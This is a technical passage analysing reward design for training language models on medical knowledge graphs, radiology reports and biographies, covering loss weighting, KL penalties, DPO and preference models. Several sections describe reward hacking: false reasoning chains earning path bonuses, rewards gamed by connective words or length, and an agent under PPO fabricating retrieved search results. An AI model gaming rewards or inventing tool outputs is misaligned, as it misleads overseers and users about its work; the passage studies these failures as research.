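Take the earlier example in which the policy names omeprazole with probability 0.5, loperamide with 0.3 and metoclopramide with 0.2. The reference output names metoclopramide. The policy samples omeprazole and gets an advantage of −1. For a softmax, the gradient of log π_y is 1 − π_y for the score of y itself and −π_v for the score of any other candidate v. The token-level loss thus pushes the three scores by −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8, and the penalty pushes them by −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. The weights decide the total:

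| λ₁ (token-level loss) | λ₂ (reward) | Omeprazole | Loperamide | Metoclopramide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.50 | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.50 | −0.29 | +0.79 |

When the token-level loss has a weight of 0.01, the other false answer gains more than the true one, almost as it would without a reference. If the reward has the 0.01 weight instead, the step is nearly the same as ordinary SFT, and the verdict has little effect on it.

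The size of the advantage matters as much as the weights. Recording rewards as percentages instead of fractions makes the reward term 100 times larger. GRPO would cancel that change when it divides by the standard deviation, but simpler algorithms would not. Similarly, summing the token-level loss over a 200-token reference instead of averaging it makes that loss 200 times larger, which increases its influence relative to the reward term.

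### What each loss can teach

The reward can only act on metoclopramide after the policy has sampled it, which happens with probability π. If metoclopramide earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the average gradient on its score is π(1 − π) from the reward, compared with 1 − π from the token-level loss on the reference output. The reward's effect is therefore π times as strong, which is a fifth at π = 0.2 and a millionth at π = 0.000001. In the second case the reward has no effect in practice, because a policy that samples eight answers at a time would name the drug in about one group out of 125,000.

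This also explains why a small weight on the token-level loss can still be useful. With weights of 0.01 and 0.99, the two pushes are equal when π is about 0.01, and the token-level loss is stronger when π is smaller.

A KL penalty doesn't help the policy find new facts. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has probabilities proportional to

π_ref(y|q) · exp(R(q, y)/β)

With β = 0.08, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^12.5, or about 268,000. An answer that starts with a probability of one in a million would end at about 21%. So the objective favours the rare true answer, but the algorithm almost never samples that answer and so almost never rewards it.

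The token-level loss has the opposite weakness, because it can't tell whether the reference is right. Suppose the reference outputs come from old articles and recommend cisapride, while an up-to-date graph contradicts that. Cisapride earns −L and every other answer earns 0. In a weighted sum, the reference pushes cisapride's score up by λ₁(1 − π), and the penalty pushes it down by λ₂Lπ(1 − π) on average. These cancel at

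π = λ₁/(λ₂L)

With equal weights and L = 1, the policy ends up recommending cisapride every time. With L = 3, it does so a third of the time. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, L cancels out and equal weights lead to cisapride half the time. Running SFT first avoids this conflict, because the old references affect training only through the KL penalty once reinforcement learning starts. With that penalty at β = 0.08 and L = 1, the odds of cisapride can still fall by a factor of 268,000.

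### Reinforcement learning without SFT

Kansal and Jha tested what happens if they leave out SFT. They applied GRPO directly to the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 64.98% before training. SFT alone reached 70.86%. Every run in the table rewarded correct answers, and some added the path reward or a reward for similarity to a written explanation. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Training questions | Correct answers only | With path reward | With similarity reward | All rewards |
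|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.36 | 67.51 | 68.03 | – |
| 10,000 | 67.56 | 64.24 | 65.74 | 68.44 |
| 24,660 | 70.18 | 68.41 | 65.77 | 68.44 |

No run beat SFT alone, and with 10,000 questions the path reward left the model slightly worse than before training. But the best run came within 0.7 points of SFT, a gap of about 25 of the 3,675 test questions, which is small enough to be sampling noise. These results suggest that reinforcement learning alone is about as good as SFT alone here.

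The case for doing both is much stronger. Training on 5,000 questions with the plain reward added 8.6 points after SFT, but only 4.4 points without it. Using all 24,660 questions for reinforcement learning alone gave 70.18%, about 9 points less than splitting them between the two stages. This fits the division of labour above, although SFT also had an advantage unrelated to the order. Its reference outputs contain reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, while the plain reward uses only the correct letter. Kansal and Jha didn't try a weighted sum or the reverse order, so the results don't show that this order is best.

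The paper uses 5,000 questions for reinforcement learning partly because this size supposedly gave the strongest results without SFT. Its table contradicts this, since both the plain reward and the path reward did best with all 24,660 questions. Training time is a better reason, because the largest runs took 65 hours on eight H100 GPUs and the smallest took 12.

The choice of weights to update in the second stage also seems to matter. Kansal and Jha's LoRA-only run ended at 66.75%, 4 points below the SFT model it started from. They conclude that combining facts requires larger changes to the model. That could explain a small improvement, but the score fell, so something in the training probably did harm. A learning rate or reward that suited the full model may not have suited the adapter.

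### Repairing single facts first

SFT leaves gaps even when it covers every fact in the graph. Fonseka and Jha wrote one training question and one validation question for each of about 6,000 triples. After SFT, their models still got between 140 and 243 of the validation questions wrong. A wrong answer can have several causes, so a language model (Qwen3.6-27B) sorted the failures:

- If the triple was wrong or too vague, they removed it from the validation set.
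- If the question didn't test the triple properly, they wrote a new one.
- If both were sound, they counted the fact as missing knowledge and fine-tuned the model on new questions about it.

They then tested the model again and repeated the process for nine or ten rounds. Fine-tuning on some facts made the model forget others, so the number of new questions for each fact depended on its history. They used three for a fact the model had just started getting wrong, five for one it had relearned and forgotten again, and seven for one it still got wrong after two repairs. After three failed repairs, they used a second model (Qwen3-32B) to decide whether to drop the fact.

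All four models reached 100% on the remaining validation questions, but this overstates their accuracy. The process selected its training facts by checking those same questions, and it dropped 20 to 47 facts per model that the second judge considered valid but impossible for the model to learn. If those facts counted as errors, accuracy would be between 99.2% and 99.7%, still higher than the 96.0% to 97.7% before repair.

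The more interesting result is what happened on longer paths. These are the accuracies (in per cent) for gastroparesis when both the training questions and the test questions came from the path alone, without supporting triples:

| Training | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 95.30 | 91.38 | 89.81 |
| SFT, then reward | 95.50 | 92.59 | 89.96 |
| SFT and repair | 96.23 | 92.38 | 90.85 |
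| SFT and repair, then reward | 97.90 | 94.33 | 92.50 |

Reinforcement learning added 0.5 points on average without repair and 1.8 points after it. The difference was larger with supporting triples, where reinforcement learning added 0.16 to 0.41 points without repair and 1.91 to 2.78 points after it. Repair alone added at most 0.43 points in that setting.

Fonseka and Jha argue that errors in single facts carry over into longer chains, so reinforcement learning starts from a model with faulty knowledge. This is plausible but doesn't fully fit the numbers. If missing facts had been holding back the longer chains, filling them in should have raised accuracy noticeably before reinforcement learning began. The first judge also found only 84 to 140 genuine gaps per model, or about 2% of the facts. The repaired models had gone through many more rounds of fine-tuning, which might have otherwise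 changed how they respond to the reward. A useful control would give a model the same amount of additional fine-tuning on randomly chosen facts. The pattern itself seems real, since it appears for both diseases and both ways of writing questions.

In early reinforcement learning trials with only two-hop questions, the models began to forget one-hop facts, so Fonseka and Jha made about a quarter of the questions one-hop.

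### Radiology reports as a worked case

Radiology provides an early example of a weighted sum. The task is to write a report from a chest X-ray, and the knowledge source is the report that a radiologist wrote for the same image. Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, minimised

L = 0.01 · L_SFT + 0.495 · L_similarity + 0.495 · L_fact

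L_similarity and L_fact are reinforcement learning losses. L_similarity uses BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts using a language model's representations of their words. L_fact uses one of two rewards. The entity reward is an F1 score for the medical terms shared by the generated report and the radiologist's report. The entailment reward also uses a classifier to check whether the sentence containing each term contradicts the closest sentence in the radiologist's report.

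In one example, the generated report describes a growing pleural effusion (a fluid collection) on the left side of the chest, but the radiologist reported none. Both reports contain "pleural" and "effusion", so the entity reward gives credit for a false finding. The entailment reward withholds that credit. However, the entailment classifier is a weak verifier, as it was only 77.8% accurate on sentence pairs that experts had labelled.

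The advantage is the sampled report's reward minus the reward of the report the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. This difference scales the reward terms, so they dominate the token-level loss less than they would from their weights alone. If the sampled report scores 0.05 higher on both rewards, the reward terms have a combined strength of 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05, which is five times the weight of the token-level loss instead of 99 times. If the two reports score the same, only the token-level loss has any effect.

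*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) kept these weights but replaced the factual reward with one that compares two graphs. A model trained on 500 annotated reports turns each report into a graph whose nodes are body parts and observations. It labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain, so a denied finding no longer matches a confirmed one. The reward is again an F1 score, and it has three versions. The first compares only the labelled nodes, the second also checks whether each node has any relation, and the third, which is the strictest, requires the same relation to the same node.

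The table shows results on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays. Clinical F1 measures agreement with the radiologist's report on five common findings, and the other two columns are the rewards from Miura and colleagues:

| Training | Clinical F1 | Entity score | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miura: token-level loss only | 44.7 | 27.3 | 24.4 |
| Miura: plus similarity | 54.9 | 35.9 | 33.0 |
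| Miura: plus similarity and entities | 56.7 | 39.5 | 34.8 |
| Miura: plus similarity and entailment | 56.7 | 38.5 | 37.9 |
| Delbrouck: token-level loss only | 44.8 | 28.0 | 26.8 |
| Delbrouck: plus similarity and graph (nodes) | 59.4 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Delbrouck: plus similarity and graph (any relation) | 62.2 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| Delbrouck: plus similarity and graph (exact relation) | 51.4 | 41.8 | 40.9 |

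Miura and colleagues report an improvement of 22.1 points in clinical F1 over the best earlier system, which scored 34.6. Their network with the ordinary loss accounts for 10.1 of those points, the similarity reward for 10.2, and the factual reward for only 1.8. The choice of factual reward changed the kind of error the model made. With the entity reward, the model included 73.2% of the findings in the radiologists' reports, up from 67.5%, but fewer than half of the findings it reported were correct. The entailment reward raised the share of reported findings that were correct from 46.3% to 50.3%, but lowered the share of the radiologists' findings that the model included to 65.1%.

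The graph reward seems to have helped more, but Delbrouck and colleagues don't list a run with the similarity reward alone, so that reward's contribution is unclear. The strictest version did worst on clinical F1. They suggest it was too demanding, because about 80% of the relations the model wrote earned no credit even when they were partly right. Designers who want to reward whole triples might therefore consider giving partial credit.

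They explain that they kept the other two losses because a model trained on the graph reward alone would list medical terms instead of writing grammatical sentences, since a list can match as many nodes as a proper sentence. Adding the reward made training much slower, even though the language model had only one transformer layer. One pass through the data took 7 to 10 hours with reinforcement learning and 50 minutes without it.

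Neither system learned to report uncertain findings. Delbrouck and colleagues' model reproduced 3.0% of the uncertain observations after training with the token-level loss, and none after training with the looser relational reward. About 30% of the words that radiologists had marked as uncertain were reported as definitely present or absent. The model may have rarely written uncertain findings before this training, which would have left the reward few examples to reinforce. The 0.01 weight on the token-level loss was evidently too small to compensate.

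### Preference pairs and facts new to the model

DPO follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives R(q, y) = β · log(π(y|q)/π_ref(y|q)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. If the probability of preferring y⁺ to y⁻ is σ(R(q, y⁺) − R(q, y⁻)), the shared term cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss. Its training step moves the weights in the direction

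β · σ(−m) · [∇log π_θ(y⁺|q) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻|q)]

where m is the quantity inside σ in the loss. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so m = 0 and σ(−m) = 0.5. The push weakens as the policy learns to separate the two outputs. With β = 0.1, it halves once the odds of y⁺ against y⁻ have grown about 59,000-fold.

For the gastroparesis question, the metoclopramide answer could be y⁺ and the denial y⁻. The loss uses only their order, so a penalty of 100 would have the same effect as a penalty of 1. The verifier has to run only once, before training. DPO also allows y⁺ to come from any source, including text the policy would never have generated, which appears to offer a way around the sampling problem.

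In practice, this can backfire. Lin, Gao and colleagues, in *FLAME* (2024), trained Llama-2 7B to write biographies, using 500 people for training and 183 for testing. They compared training texts that the model had written from memory with texts that it had written with retrieved passages in its prompt. FActScore gives factual precision in per cent, and the last two columns give the average number of claims per biography:

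| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, writing from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on texts from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on texts with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, better against worse texts from memory | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, texts with retrieval against texts from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

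The texts written with retrieval were much more accurate, but training on them made the model less accurate. The effect was small with SFT, at about two more wrong claims per biography, and much larger with DPO. Lin, Gao and colleagues think that these texts contain facts the model doesn't know, so the model learns to state unfamiliar details in general. This would also explain why DPO did more damage. Unfamiliar detail is probably the most consistent difference between y⁺ and y⁻ in these pairs, and DPO strengthens whatever separates them. At test time, the model has no passages to take such details from, so it invents them.

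FLAME, a method from Lin, Gao and colleagues, avoids training the model on facts that are new to it. For instructions that need a factual answer, SFT uses the model's own answers instead of human ones. DPO then uses two sets of preference pairs, one for following instructions and one for factual accuracy. For each factual pair, a verifier scores four sampled answers by their share of correct claims. FLAME pairs the best answer with the worst, but discards the pair if the two differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

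With Llama-2 70B, standard training gave a FActScore of 42.3 on biographies and FLAME gave 47.9. Wrong claims fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, while correct ones rose slightly. On general instructions, GPT-4 preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time, so the answers did not become less helpful. But before either kind of training, the model had scored 53.1 when given five sample biographies in its prompt. The biographies it wrote then were shorter, which partly explains the higher score, but FLAME still only reduced the loss of accuracy from training and did not eliminate it.

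They also tried a single reward that added the instruction score (1 to 5) to five times the factual score (0 to 1). It performed about as well as separate pairs. Multiplying by five puts the two scores on similar scales, and a weighted sum of losses needs the same precaution.

Later work on newer models suggests the same. In Ren and colleagues' KnowRL experiments, the supervised baseline refused less often, so it gave more wrong answers as well as more correct ones. Li and colleagues' KLCF avoids the problem by not trying to teach the model new facts.

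This is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model on a specialist source, because SFT is the practical way to add facts that the model never produces, but it may also encourage the model to invent others. The Princeton studies don't show how serious this side effect is. Accuracy rose after SFT on thousands of facts, but the tests were multiple-choice, so a model could not invent an answer outside the four options. Measuring the side effect would require asking open-ended questions, before and after SFT, about facts that the graph doesn't contain.

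## When the reward measures resemblance instead of truth

FLAME's experiments suggest that a model can learn the style of a well-informed text without learning its facts. Rewards that count shared words, entities or triples encourage this, because they give a high score to any text that resembles the reference, even if it is false, and a low score to a true text that is worded differently. Path coverage is an easy case to study because its scores can be calculated by hand.

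### A false chain that earns the full bonus

Take a multiple-choice version of the question about which drug treats the stomach disorder that diabetes can cause, and compare two outputs:

- "Gastroparesis is a cause of diabetes mellitus, which metoclopramide treats. The stomach disorder needs omeprazole." The final answer is omeprazole.
- "DM can slow stomach emptying, and Reglan relieves this." The final answer is metoclopramide.

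The omeprazole output contains all four words of the path's entities but gets every relation wrong. Under Kansal and Jha's formula it has full coverage, so its path reward is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. Subtracting 1 for the wrong answer leaves a total of 0.5. The metoclopramide output is entirely true but uses an abbreviation and a brand name, so its path reward is 0 and its total is 0.1. If these two outputs form a group, GRPO assigns an advantage of +1 to the false output and −1 to the true one.

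This exact reversal is probably rare. With these weights, a wrong answer can outrank a right one only if the right one contains fewer than two of the path's words (for any path of up to 24 words), and most correct reasoning about diabetic gastroparesis will contain both "diabetes" and "gastroparesis". A more common problem is a pair of wrong answers, where neither should be rewarded but the one with more path words gets +1. If the policy answers a question correctly half the time, a quarter of its pairs consist of two wrong answers, and in those pairs the reward only trains the policy to use more of the path's words.

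Coverage can also penalise good reasoning. In the five-hop question about the teenager with Ewing's sarcoma, the entities on the path contain seven words. The published reasoning uses four of them ("Ewing's", "sarcoma", "pregnancy" and "oxandrolone") and leaves out the irrelevant brain neoplasms and hydroxycarbamide. It would earn a path reward of about 0.99 out of 1.5, and the model could earn the rest only by mentioning the irrelevant entities. Two of the four words it uses also appear in the question, so any model that restates the question gets credit for them.

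### Why a bonus can change the best policy

Researchers call an extra reward for intermediate progress reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. They give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a step from s to s′. The factor γ discounts later rewards and can be set to 1 for text, where a state is the prompt plus everything written so far. A step to a higher potential earns a bonus, and a step back costs the same amount.

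Over a whole output, these bonuses add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. If all finished outputs have a potential of 0, every output for a given prompt receives the same total, −Φ(start), so the bonus can't change which output is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any bonus that lacks this form changes the best policy in at least one task. They discuss a simulated cyclist that received a bonus for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

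Path coverage acts like a potential that rises with each new path word. But training never subtracts the bonus at the end, so a finished output with more path words keeps a higher total reward. Subtracting it would restore the guarantee that a potential-based bonus doesn't change which policy is optimal. It would also make the bonus useless, because every output would gain the same constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. A potential-based bonus could help only if training gave credit to separate steps, as *DeepSeekMath*'s step-by-step version of GRPO does.

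A bonus for the whole output therefore either has no effect or can change what the policy should do. Such a change can be intended, as it is for Kansal and Jha, who want to change how the model reasons as well as what it answers. It is a problem when the designer wants valid reasoning but the bonus measures words.

### Hits, repetition, length and caps

All three Princeton studies restrict the bonus in some way. The simplest restriction requires two hits for the extra 0.3, but the single name "diabetes mellitus" is enough to meet it.

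Kansal and Jha describe the factor for repetitive text as a way to reduce reward hacking and prevent the language from collapsing. Its main effect must be to prevent collapse, because coverage counts each word only once, so repeating "metoclopramide" adds no reward.

Length is a more serious loophole, because coverage doesn't penalize irrelevant words and a long enough ramble will eventually contain the whole path. Stephen and Jha call this a common failure and subtract a penalty that starts at a soft length limit and rises to 1 at the maximum length. This stops the rambling, but a short list of the right names still earns the full coverage reward.

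Stephen and Jha also cap the path reward at 0.8, and they give 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. I think this cap protects in two separate ways.

The capped version always scores a wrong answer below a right one, since the best possible wrong answer gets −0.2 and a right answer gets at least 0 even with the full length penalty. It also removes the incentive to mention everything, because an output reaches the cap once it covers 62.5% of the path's words. The reasoning about Ewing's sarcoma would earn 0.76 out of 0.8 under this version, compared with 0.99 out of 1.5 under the original.

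### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

Both follow-up studies make the path reward depend on the final answer, which they call gating. Stephen and Jha's version, from May 2026, is

R_path = min((0.8 · coverage + 0.3 · [at least two hits]) · ρ, 0.8) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

where ρ is the factor for repetition. Fonseka and Jha's version, from September 2026, uses the same gate with the original weights (1.2 and 0.3, capped at 1.5) and the original 0.1 and −1 for the answer. Both papers argue that a model shouldn't earn partial credit for mentioning relevant concepts on the way to a wrong conclusion. With the gate, the omeprazole output drops from 0.5 to −1, well below the 0.1 for the true answer in synonyms. Two wrong answers no longer compete on vocabulary either.

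In Stephen and Jha's paper, the text applies the gate, but the pseudocode adds the path reward to every output. If the training program followed the pseudocode, the cap would still have kept wrong answers below right ones, but the path reward would have ranked wrong answers against each other, as before.

A gate doesn't stop the policy from trading accuracy for coverage. Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time and uses half of the path's words. Another policy always uses all of them. The table shows how accurate the second policy must be to earn the same average reward:

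| Reward | Accuracy needed with full coverage (%) |
|---|---|
| Kansal and Jha, no gate | 35 |
| Fonseka and Jha, gate | 69 |
| Stephen and Jha, gate and lower cap | 87 |

The gate alone closes much of the gap, and the smaller bonus closes most of the rest. However, these figures are average rewards, and GRPO trains on rewards normalised within each group. A group of four might contain one wrong answer and three right ones, which cover all, half and none of the path's words. With Fonseka and Jha's weights, the right answer with no path words gets an advantage of −0.33, so training makes a correct answer less likely because of its wording. With Stephen and Jha's weights, the same answer gets +0.11.

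If all four answers are right, even the lower cap gives no protection. Suppose two of them have full coverage, one has half and one has none. The one with none gets −1.72, about as bad as a wrong answer among three right ones. Groups with four right answers are common after SFT. Stephen and Jha's SFT model was right on 87.3% of test questions, and if it had the same chance on every training question, about 58% of groups would contain four right answers. The real share is probably higher, since the training questions had only two hops and some would have been much easier than others. In these groups, rewards differ only because of path words, repetition and length. Stephen and Jha set the cap to keep correctness the dominant signal, but normalisation cancels that effect wherever every answer is correct.

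The gate also doesn't penalize a false chain of reasoning if it ends in the correct answer. Under Fonseka and Jha's reward, "Gastroparesis is a cause of diabetes mellitus, which metoclopramide treats", followed by the correct option, earns 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6, while the true answer worded with synonyms still earns 0.1.

The model reasoning published by Kansal and Jha contains an error of this kind. In the Ewing's sarcoma question, the trained model picks the right option, the need for contraception, but writes that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age", which is false and undercuts its argument. Neither the answer reward nor the path reward would penalise this error, with or without a gate.

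There is little direct evidence for gating. Fonseka and Jha credit Stephen and Jha with showing that it makes training more stable, but Stephen and Jha list only three models for evaluation: the untrained model, one with SFT, and one with SFT and the gated reward. Comparing these models doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. On hard questions, gating also means that the path reward gives no guidance when every answer in a group is wrong, which is one of Stephen and Jha's reasons for running SFT first.

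### Checking relations and claims

A stricter reward could look at relations as well as names. The table compares path coverage with the exact triple matching used in *Explore-on-Graph* and with the share of claims that a source supports. It assumes a verifier that makes no mistakes and a source that covers every fact mentioned:

| Reasoning | Path coverage | Exact triples | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
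| "Diabetes mellitus is a cause of gastroparesis, which metoclopramide treats." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "DM can slow stomach emptying, and Reglan relieves this." | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Gastroparesis is a cause of diabetes mellitus, which metoclopramide treats." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Aspirin relieves headaches, and insulin lowers blood sugar." | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Exact matching does no better than coverage here, because it ignores order and the false chain contains every part of both triples. It is stricter than coverage in other cases, since it would catch a chain that never used the words "cause of" or "treats".

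Extracting triples with their direction would catch the false chain. But the extractor has to recognise "Reglan" and "relieves" and record negation separately. Strict matching can also leave the policy with too little to learn from, which Delbrouck and colleagues suspected of their strictest radiology reward.

An entailment check handles synonyms, direction and negation, at least when the verifier works, but it gives a full score to the sentence about aspirin and insulin, which is true and useless. If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, the policy can also raise it by saying less. Checking claims one at a time does not test whether the conclusion follows from them, so the path from Obama to Hawaii through McCain would pass if each of its edges were true.

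A sensible combination would give points for a reference triple only if the verifier finds it stated in the right direction, subtract points for contradicted claims, and keep a separate reward for the answer. This would address the failures in the table, but it would take much more compute per output than counting words, and none of these studies tested it against a reward for correct answers alone.

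### Rewards that paid for appearance

Kansal and Jha tried two other rewards before settling on path coverage. Their similarity reward compares the words in the model's reasoning with those in an explanation written by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

R_sim = (number of shared words / number of words in either text) · φ

where φ is the factor for repetition and each distinct word counts once. Suppose the explanation is "Diabetes mellitus can cause gastroparesis, and metoclopramide treats gastroparesis." Swapping the two conditions gives "Gastroparesis can cause diabetes mellitus, and metoclopramide treats gastroparesis." The sentences contain the same set of words, so the false one scores a perfect 1. The true sentence about DM and Reglan shares only "can" and "and" with the explanation and scores 0.13.

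Their "thinking quality" reward doesn't depend on the medical content. Half of it is for reasoning longer than 20 characters, 30% is for the number of words like "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally", and 20% is for numbered lists. A "1." followed by a few connectives would earn most of the reward.

Kansal and Jha report that the thinking reward often led to reward hacking and that the similarity reward encouraged mimicry of style. Both claims are plausible, but they publish no hacked outputs or counts, and their accuracy figures only partly support the claims. The thinking reward appears only in runs that combine all the rewards, including the run that collapsed after SFT. Without SFT, the same combination beat the path reward at both training sizes they tried, by 4.2 points with 10,000 questions but by only 0.03 with 24,660. The similarity reward also beat the path reward at two of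 the three sizes without SFT. These results don't show that rewarding path coverage avoids a weakness of the similarity reward.

KG-R1, described in *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is a more vivid case. Its policy is a 3-billion-parameter model that queries a graph over several turns. A server inserts the results into the text between special markers, and the policy reads them before its next step. The reward covers the format of each turn, the validity of each query and the correctness of the answer. It also includes a retrieval score, which is 1 if any correct entity appears anywhere in the retrieved information.

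When the researchers replaced their GRPO-style algorithm with PPO, the policy started writing the server's results itself. Asked who directed *Inception*, it produced a fake result listing Christopher Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. It then answered that Nolan had directed the film with the other four as co-directors. If the scoring program accepted the fake result as retrieved text, the retrieval score would have been 1, because one of the names was right and adding names can raise this score but never lower it.

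The paper attributes this to PPO's value function, which couldn't distinguish invented results from real ones. This could reinforce fake text even if the text earned no reward. PPO can credit a step with the change in the value function's estimate, so if the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.9 after a convincing fake, the policy gets a credit of 0.5 for writing it. If training instead used the full return up to the end of the output, those changes would cancel, as the potentials do in reward shaping. The obvious remedy is to score only text that the server returned.

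Accuracy with PPO was 59.6% on WebQSP and 35.7% on CWQ, compared with 82.8% and 65.3% for the original algorithm. The paper doesn't report how often the policy invented results, so it's unclear how much of the difference those inventions explain.

The loose retrieval score was still useful with the original algorithm, where removing it lowered accuracy by 4.0 points on WebQSP and 2.7 on CWQ. But on CWQ, the policy answered 65.3% of questions correctly while retrieving a correct entity for only 52.1%. It seems to have answered at least 13% of the questions from memory or by guessing, rather than from the graph.

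### How well overlap agrees with human judgement

Relying on overlap would be less of a problem if overlap scores usually agreed with experts. Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this for radiology in *Evaluating Progress in Automatic Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Generation*. They compared radiologists' error counts for candidate reports with several automatic scores, including word overlap and the overlap between graphs of findings. A combination of the scores matched the radiologists' ranking of the reports more closely than any single score did. This suggests that each score detects only some of the errors that matter to experts.

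Agreement on a fixed set of texts doesn't guarantee that a score will work as a reward, since training searches for texts on which the score is wrong. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, tested several scores as GRPO rewards for long answers to general questions:

- ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference share in the same order, allowing gaps.
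- BERTScore compares the meanings of their words, as in Miura and colleagues' radiology reward.
- PrefBERT, their own method, is a 150-million-parameter model that reads the reference and the answer and predicts a quality rating. It learned from about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5.
- GRM-Llama-3B is a reward model trained on preferences, and doesn't use a reference.

GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated answers to 150 prompts, 50 from each of three datasets, without seeing which model had written them. The human scores below are averages over the three datasets:

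| Reward for the 3-billion-parameter model | GPT-4 score | Human score | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3.59 | 3.27 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.20 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.18 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.55 | 258 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.52 | 710 |

The overlap rewards left the model slightly worse than before training, according to both GPT-4 and the human raters, while PrefBERT improved it. Li and colleagues report somewhat different overall human scores, but their 3.36 for PrefBERT must be a mistake, because it is lower than PrefBERT's score on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). Training with GRM-Llama-3B mostly made the model's answers longer, which GPT-4 rated highly but the human raters did not.

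ROUGE-L scores rose by only 0.05 during training, and Li and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak. The differences in ROUGE-L between answers to the same prompt probably had little to do with quality. A narrow range of scores can't fully explain the small gain, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would enlarge small differences.

These results are stronger evidence that word overlap is a poor reward than that PrefBERT measures truth. Like word overlap, PrefBERT scores an answer against a reference, and some of the references came from Reddit and may be wrong. The raters considered factual accuracy along with clarity, relevance and other qualities, so a higher score may reflect better presentation. The share of answers with structured formatting rose from 29% to 81% after training with PrefBERT, and raters often found such answers easier to read. The formatting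 could also have helped raters guess which model wrote an answer.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results with word overlap. It used GRPO to train models to follow instructions, with BLEU as the reward. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in an answer also appear in a reference. The resulting models were competitive with models trained on a learned reward model. Human raters found the two sets of answers about equally good, and the BLEU-trained models' answers were more factually grounded. The method relies on high-quality references and selects difficult instructions for training. Better references may explain much of the contrast with ROUGE-L, since a carefully written answer is more useful to imitate than a casual Reddit post.

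Overlap also did well as a reward in Kansal and Jha's own ablation, where training on path coverage alone, with no reward for the answer, raised accuracy almost exactly as much as rewarding correct answers did. This is possibly because the correct answer is usually the last entity on the path, so the policy earns credit for naming it. Results from single runs call for caution, and Qwen models have sometimes improved even with random rewards.

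Rewarding overlap therefore seems to work when the reference is accurate and the policy's more reference-like answers also tend to be more correct. That tendency can hold early in training and disappear later, because the policy learns whatever raises the score. A designer can check for this by having experts periodically grade a sample of high-scoring outputs during training. If the reward keeps rising while the experts' grades do not, the policy is learning to resemble the source without becoming more correct.

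## Comparison with reward models trained on human preferences

Expert grades can also become the reward itself, as in RLHF, where the policy earns reward for answers that people would probably approve of.

### From pairs of answers to a score

Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is often easier and more reliable than giving each answer an absolute score. The reward model assigns a score r to each answer, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference into a probability:

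P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ is the other one. The loss is −log P.

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a cautious answer that recommends metoclopramide for gastroparesis and 2.0 to a confident answer that recommends omeprazole. If the rater chooses metoclopramide, P is σ(−0.8) = 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. The gradient has magnitude 0.69 for each score, so a step of that size raises the chosen score to 1.89 and lowers the other to 1.31, which reduces the loss to 0.44. If the confident answer had misled the rater into choosing omeprazole, the same formula would have increased the gap in that answer's favor.

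A preference model is trained on pairs of answers, and its loss depends only on the difference between their two scores, so no particular score means "false". If all the answers in a group are wrong, a verifier can give each of them −1, and these equal rewards provide no learning signal for GRPO. A preference model still ranks the answers, so GRPO trains the policy to write the most appealing wrong answer.

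A small bias among raters can also have a large effect on the policy. If 60% of raters prefer the omeprazole answer, the reward model's loss is lowest when it scores that answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the true one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of reward models, used a KL coefficient of 0.05 in its training runs. At that value, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of the omeprazole answer over the true one by 1.5^20, or about 3,300. Training usually stops well before that point, but it moves the policy in that direction.

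### Cost, auditing and ageing

| | Preference model | Knowledge-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Expected approval | Agreement with a source |
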